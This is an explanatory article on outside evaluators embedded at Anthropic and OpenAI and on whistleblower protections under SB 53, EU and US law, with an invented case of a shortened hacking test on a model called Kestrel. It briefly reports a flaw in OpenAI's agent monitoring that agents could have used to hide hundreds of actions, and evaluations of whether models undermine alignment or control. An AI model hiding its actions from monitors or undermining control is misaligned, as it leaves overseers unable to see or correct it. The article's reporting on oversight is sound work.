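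Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic told its staff to share information with the team, apart from some categories that include model architecture, which it considers especially likely to leak. An Anthropic researcher who worried, like Balesni, that a new design would make models unmonitorable would therefore have trouble explaining the concern fully to METR.

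METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to trust it for much of the reasoning.

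OpenAI's first trial was smaller, with METR and Redwood Research each sending one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to test the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

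The November agreements give outsiders more time but still limit them to particular questions. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will examine whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. It can suggest names for OpenAI's list of approved employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

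| Arrangement | Access | Conversations with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people; internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Staff should share information outside the excluded categories | No veto; METR can publicly question redactions |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Two people, accompanied on site; internal code and documents | Some technical staff | Broad summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
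| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and claims | Only employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | Not stated | Its own report, with redactions and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

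Even an authorised employee may find it hard to get a warning into one of these reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement that Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that managers had ignored an alarm for two days. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the employee had said.

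Transluce can bypass OpenAI's executives by taking a dispute about access or redactions directly to the company's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full findings. A director could then read evidence that the company had kept from the public, though the committee would still have to decide to act on it.

The companies also choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this could weaken the evaluators' independence. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. An evaluator hoping for a long contract has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, much as an employee does. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the arrangements did not meet Altman's pledge.

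### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers at AI companies if their work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most employees who test models for dangerous capabilities should qualify, but a fairness specialist or government-relations officer might not.

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee with such cause may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists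 or outside evaluators.

An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns, give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

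In the dispute at OpenAI, SB 53 might protect concerns that Korbak raised with his managers if he reasonably believed that the loss of monitoring created the kind of danger the law covers. It would not protect his messages to METR, even though talking to METR was part of his job. A court would have to separate the two, which would be difficult if both expressed the same worry.

An older California law protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of state or federal law to a manager or a government agency. It would protect a member of the responsible AI team who reported Kestrel's advertisements because she thought they broke consumer protection law, but it wouldn't protect her for complaining that Kestrel makes too many mistakes in Bengali if no law forbids those mistakes.

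The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act itself from August 2026. An employee can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive also protects her if she goes public after the authorities fail to act within the required time, usually three months, or if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. If her employer then dismisses her, it has to prove that it had another reason.

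American federal law protects whistleblowers subject by subject. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It has covered Anthropic's employees since the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. An employee who thought the company had misled investors about its safeguards could use the act, but not one who only thought the safeguards were weak. Another federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

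In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no other law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make workers give up this protection.

### A test cut short

In this invented case, a tester in San Francisco plans to let an AI model, Kestrel, make 200 attempts to break into a simulated hospital network. After 80 failures, her manager ends the test because another team needs the computers. He tells the launch review that Kestrel never succeeded. This is accurate, and the tester knows of no law against running a shorter test.

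She still has a reason to worry. If Kestrel had a 1% chance of breaking in on each attempt, it would fail all 80 attempts about 45% of the time (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45), but all 200 only about 13% of the time. The shorter test is much more likely to miss a weakness that a patient criminal would find. But the manager could fairly reply that she has no evidence that Kestrel can break in at all.

An employee who reports a missing test result takes a risk if she relies on SB 53's protection for reports of danger. A court might decide that the missing result did not give her reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. Grassley's bill would leave her with a similar problem, since it also requires a specific danger.

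Reading the company's published documents could strengthen her position. If its safety framework promised 200 attempts, ending the test early may have broken SB 53, and she could report that to the attorney general without proving that Kestrel was dangerous. The same would be true if the company published a report claiming it had completed every planned test, because the law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer has followed its framework. If the framework promised only "appropriate testing", she would have much less to rely on.

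If she worked in Dublin, she could argue that the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them properly, and that a test too short to find the danger defeats the purpose of the rule. She might lose, but she would not need to find an exact promise of 200 attempts. The directive probably would not protect her job in San Francisco.

She might also consider telling an embedded evaluator. Under terms like Anthropic's with METR, she could describe the shortened test as she would to a colleague, since it reveals nothing about Kestrel's architecture. Under terms like Apollo Research's with OpenAI, the company would first have to authorise the conversation, and then either confirm what she had said or leave Apollo to find the test records itself. Company policy might permit her to talk in both cases, but SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the evaluator.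 Telling a journalist would be even riskier, because she would probably break her confidentiality agreement and give her employer an easy reason to dismiss her.

A careful lawyer would probably tell her to compare the test with the published framework first and keep company files off her own devices. She could then use the anonymous channel to ask for the other 120 attempts before launch. The company would have to update her monthly on what it was doing about her report, but Kestrel might go on sale before the first update.
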